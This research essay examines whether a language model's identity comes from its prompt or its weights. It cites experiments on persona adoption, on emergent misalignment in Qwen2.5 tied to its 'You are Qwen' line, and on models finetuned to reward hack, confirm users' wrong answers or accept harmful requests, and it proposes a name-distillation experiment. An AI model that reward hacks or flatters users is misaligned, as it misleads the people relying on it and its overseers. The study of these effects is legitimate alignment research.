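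*PersonaScope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues) measured how fully models spoke and identified as characters such as Voldemort, and how much their behaviour changed on questions involving values. Most combinations of model, character and method produced a convincing voice but little change in behaviour. Behaviour changed substantially only when the model also identified as the character. Taking on an identity may therefore be necessary for such a change, but it isn't sufficient.

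A model can also take on an identity when nothing in its prompt resembles an instruction to do so. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that filling the context with harmless biographical facts about Hitler, such as his birthplace and taste in music, made the model substantially less aligned. This favours the view that models infer their identity from facts. But when these facts were mixed with ordinary statements by an AI, and only the facts had formatting tags, the model identified as Hitler in nearly every test with a tagged question, while untagged questions did not bring out the persona. A match in format can therefore determine which identity a model uses, as the third explanation predicts.

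There is less evidence on paraphrases. In one experiment, researchers gave 15 models an account of what they were and asked them to rate switching to various other accounts. An account that described the model as its trained weights averaged 0.59 on a scale from −2 to 2, and a complete rewording of it averaged 0.58. So small a difference counts against the third explanation, but a model might rate two prompts equally and still behave differently under them.

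When the trained identity is strong, the prompt may change what a model calls itself without changing what it takes itself to be. Claude's constitution seems to aim for this. A company can have Claude answer as Aria, but can't instruct it to abandon its core identity, and Claude should never directly deny being Claude. A model trained this way might introduce itself as Aria and still act on what it has learned about Claude. To test this, researchers could train a model to call itself Pangolin, teach it that Pangolin answers in German and Aardvark in French, and then tell it in the prompt that it is Aardvark. If it called itself Aardvark but answered in German, the prompt would be controlling its name while the weights controlled which identity's behavior it followed.

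### Removing "You are Qwen" from the training data

Research on emergent misalignment tests the third explanation more directly. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice. *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment* finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on several datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. The datasets contain no system prompts, so Qwen2.5's chat template adds one that begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud."

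The researchers then repeated the finetuning with an empty system prompt, which stops the template from adding the line. When they tested both versions of the model with the line present, the version trained without it was much less misaligned. Both had learned from the same bad advice, so the difference must come from the prompt used in training. The researchers concluded that a match between the training and test prompts is a key reason why the bad behaviour spreads.

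If only a match between training and test mattered, removing the line from both should have fully restored the misalignment. The researchers told a commenter that doing so made only a small difference. The line may therefore affect what the model learns as well as when the model shows it. For example, the line might connect the bad advice with an identity that Alibaba already trained under the same line.

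The commenter also asked whether the line's meaning mattered. Any text that appears in both training and testing might have the same effect, or any identity, even an invented one. The commenter had heard anecdotal evidence for both and suggested four replacements for the Qwen line:

- a prompt of similar length that doesn't mention identity
- a prompt that gives another name
- "You are a helpful assistant" alone
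- a paraphrase of the original

The researchers had no results for any of these. They replied that the meaning probably didn't matter as long as the prompt resembled the one the developer had used consistently in assistant training, and that even gibberish might then work. If they are right, "You are Qwen" worked in this experiment because the text was familiar, and the model didn't need to read it as a fact or an instruction.

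Another commenter doubted the result itself, because they had trained the same model with an empty prompt and still produced emergent misalignment. They also questioned whether the differences were statistically significant. The researchers responded with separate results for four datasets and said that removing the line had reduced misalignment in every case. Their main measure was accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model's accuracy on it can fall because the model has become less honest, less knowledgeable or less coherent. The researchers also reported a similar general trend on open-ended questions.

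Seed-OSS-36B, another open model, has no default system prompt but still developed emergent misalignment, so a line stating the model's identity isn't necessary for it. The researchers suggest that Seed's training may have built into its weights whatever the prompt does for Qwen2.5. If so, a trained identity can have the same effect as a prompted one, at least for habits learned from examples. But the same result would be expected if all that mattered was whether the system prompt matched between training and test, because Seed had none in either.

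### How far a habit spreads beyond its training prompt

Some of the missing comparisons appear in an October 2026 paper, although it tested different models. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, finetuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to mention goblins, reason briefly, confirm users' wrong answers or reward hack. They trained a separate model for each combination of behaviour and system prompt, using 15 prompts, which gave 2 × 4 × 15 = 120 models. For each one, they compared how often the behaviour appeared with the training prompt and with other prompts:

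narrowness = rate with the training prompt − average rate with other prompts

A narrowness near zero means the behaviour spread to the other prompts, provided the model learned it at all. The next table includes some of these results and some from another experiment, in which the researchers trained Llama to give risky financial advice and measured misaligned answers to general questions.

| Training prompt | Behaviour | With the training prompt | With other prompts |
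|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" (Qwen3-4B) | Mentioning goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| "You are a helpful assistant" (Qwen3-4B) | Reward hacking | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Average of three other prompts | Mentioning goblins | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Average of three other prompts | Reward hacking | 78.0% | 27.0% |
| A random code (Llama) | Misaligned answers | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| "You are a homunculus" (Llama) | Misaligned answers | 67.0% | 27.7% |

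Zhao and colleagues explain the pattern with a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays when the prompt doesn't specify another character. They propose that this persona influences the model's behaviour under every prompt. If the training prompt brings out something close to the default persona, finetuning changes it and the new habit spreads to other prompts. If the prompt brings out a very different character, the habit mostly stays with that character.

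To measure how close two personas were, the researchers compared the model's average internal state under each prompt. The further a prompt's state was from the default before finetuning, the narrower the habit tended to be afterwards, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They also changed the distance deliberately by training a model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt. After they taught this model to reward hack under the same prompt, narrowness was −0.1 percentage points, compared with 18.5 without the earlier training.

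The random code gives the commenter's objection some support. Repeating the training text made misaligned answers more common by

60.7 − 49.3 = 11.4

percentage points, even though the text said nothing about identity. A constant prompt can therefore have an effect regardless of its meaning. But the homunculus prompt made a difference of 39.3 points, so the content of a prompt matters too.

The default persona could also explain the difference between Qwen2.5 and Seed. Qwen2.5 normally runs with the line "You are Qwen", so an empty system prompt may be unusual for it and bring out something other than its default persona. Bad habits learned under that condition would then spread less. An empty prompt is normal for Seed, so the same training would change its default persona. Researchers could check this by measuring the distance between Qwen2.5's internal states with an empty prompt and with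 the Qwen line. The explanation would still have to account for the commenter who trained Qwen2.5 with an empty prompt and got a misaligned model.

Zhao and colleagues also tested where in the text the finetuned models stored these habits by replacing a finetuned model's internal state with the original model's, either at the system prompt or at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Narrow habits depended more on the system prompt, while broad ones depended more on the marker. In one model trained with "You are a helpful assistant", replacing the state at the marker in a single layer reduced reward hacking from 72% to 46%. A habit can evidently become attached to the marker, where a model with an empty system prompt would have to retrieve its trained name.

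A habit attached to the default persona can also persist under a prompt that forbids it. The researchers finetuned Qwen3-4B, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests. It then accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse reduced this only to 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none. If names work in the same way, telling a model that it is Aardvark might weaken a habit it learned as Pangolin without removing it. However, none of the 15 training prompts gave a model its own name or another assistant's, and the models learned from examples of the behaviour rather than descriptions.

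### Distilling the name and removing the prompt

The researchers who tested Qwen3-32B propose an experiment to find out whether the model treats its prompt as an instruction. They would prompt it to be a particular persona, ask it questions about itself, and finetune it on its answers. This is context distillation, the method used to train a small model to call itself EdgeRunner AI. They would then remove the prompt and test the model on the same false beliefs. If it gave more false answers than it had with the prompt, it would probably be because it now identified more firmly with the persona. Fewer false answers would suggest that it had been following an instruction.

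If false answers fall after the name is distilled into the weights, it could be because the model no longer has an instruction to follow. It could also be because the name is no longer in the context, so the model has to retrieve it before it can retrieve anything else, and it can't complete both lookups. Letting the model reason in writing would help to separate these explanations.

Pangolin's habit of answering in German would make a better test than a false belief, which the model might correct as it reasons. Let *G* be the rate of German replies to English questions after training on documents about Pangolin. The share of the prompt's effect that survives distillation is

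[*G*(distilled name) − *G*(no name)] / [*G*(prompted name) − *G*(no name)]

where only the model with the prompted name has a system prompt. The comparison makes sense only if the prompt increases German replies in the first place.

| Share without written reasoning | Share with written reasoning | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 1 | The model only needs to know its name. |
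| Near 0 | Near 1 | The prompt was saving a lookup. |
| Near 0 | Near 0, although the model writes that it is Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German | The prompt was an instruction or a familiar cue. |

In the last case, the researchers could restore the request in unfamiliar words, such as "Please answer as the assistant known as Pangolin would." If the model replied in German again, it was probably following an instruction. If only the original wording produced German replies, the prompt was more likely a cue the model had learned in training.

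The order of training matters. If the researchers distilled the prompt after the model had read that Pangolin answers in German, some of the distillation answers might be in German. The model would then learn the habit from those examples, and its name might play no role. Distilling the name first, from a model that has never read about Pangolin, avoids this. The researchers would then have to check that training on the documents hadn't made the model forget its name. They would also need a control copy with the name Aardvark distilled into it.

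The model itself should write the answers used for distillation, because finetuning on another model's answers can pass on that model's name, as happened in *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*. The prompt should give only the name, with no further instructions. The EdgeRunner prompt also told the model when to give its name, so distillation may have taught it little more than to obey that instruction.

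A distilled name might also hold up better than a prompted one when a user disputes it, as Anthropic reports for facts about the world. If a model defended its distilled name but still answered in English, a weak belief about its identity probably wouldn't be the reason.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Lazaridis and colleagues did the first half, distilling a name and removing the prompt, but then tested only whether the model gave the name and could still do mathematics. The Qwen model that began calling itself Claude without adopting Claude's positions on China is the closest to the second half, but the researchers hadn't first taught it anything about how Claude behaves.
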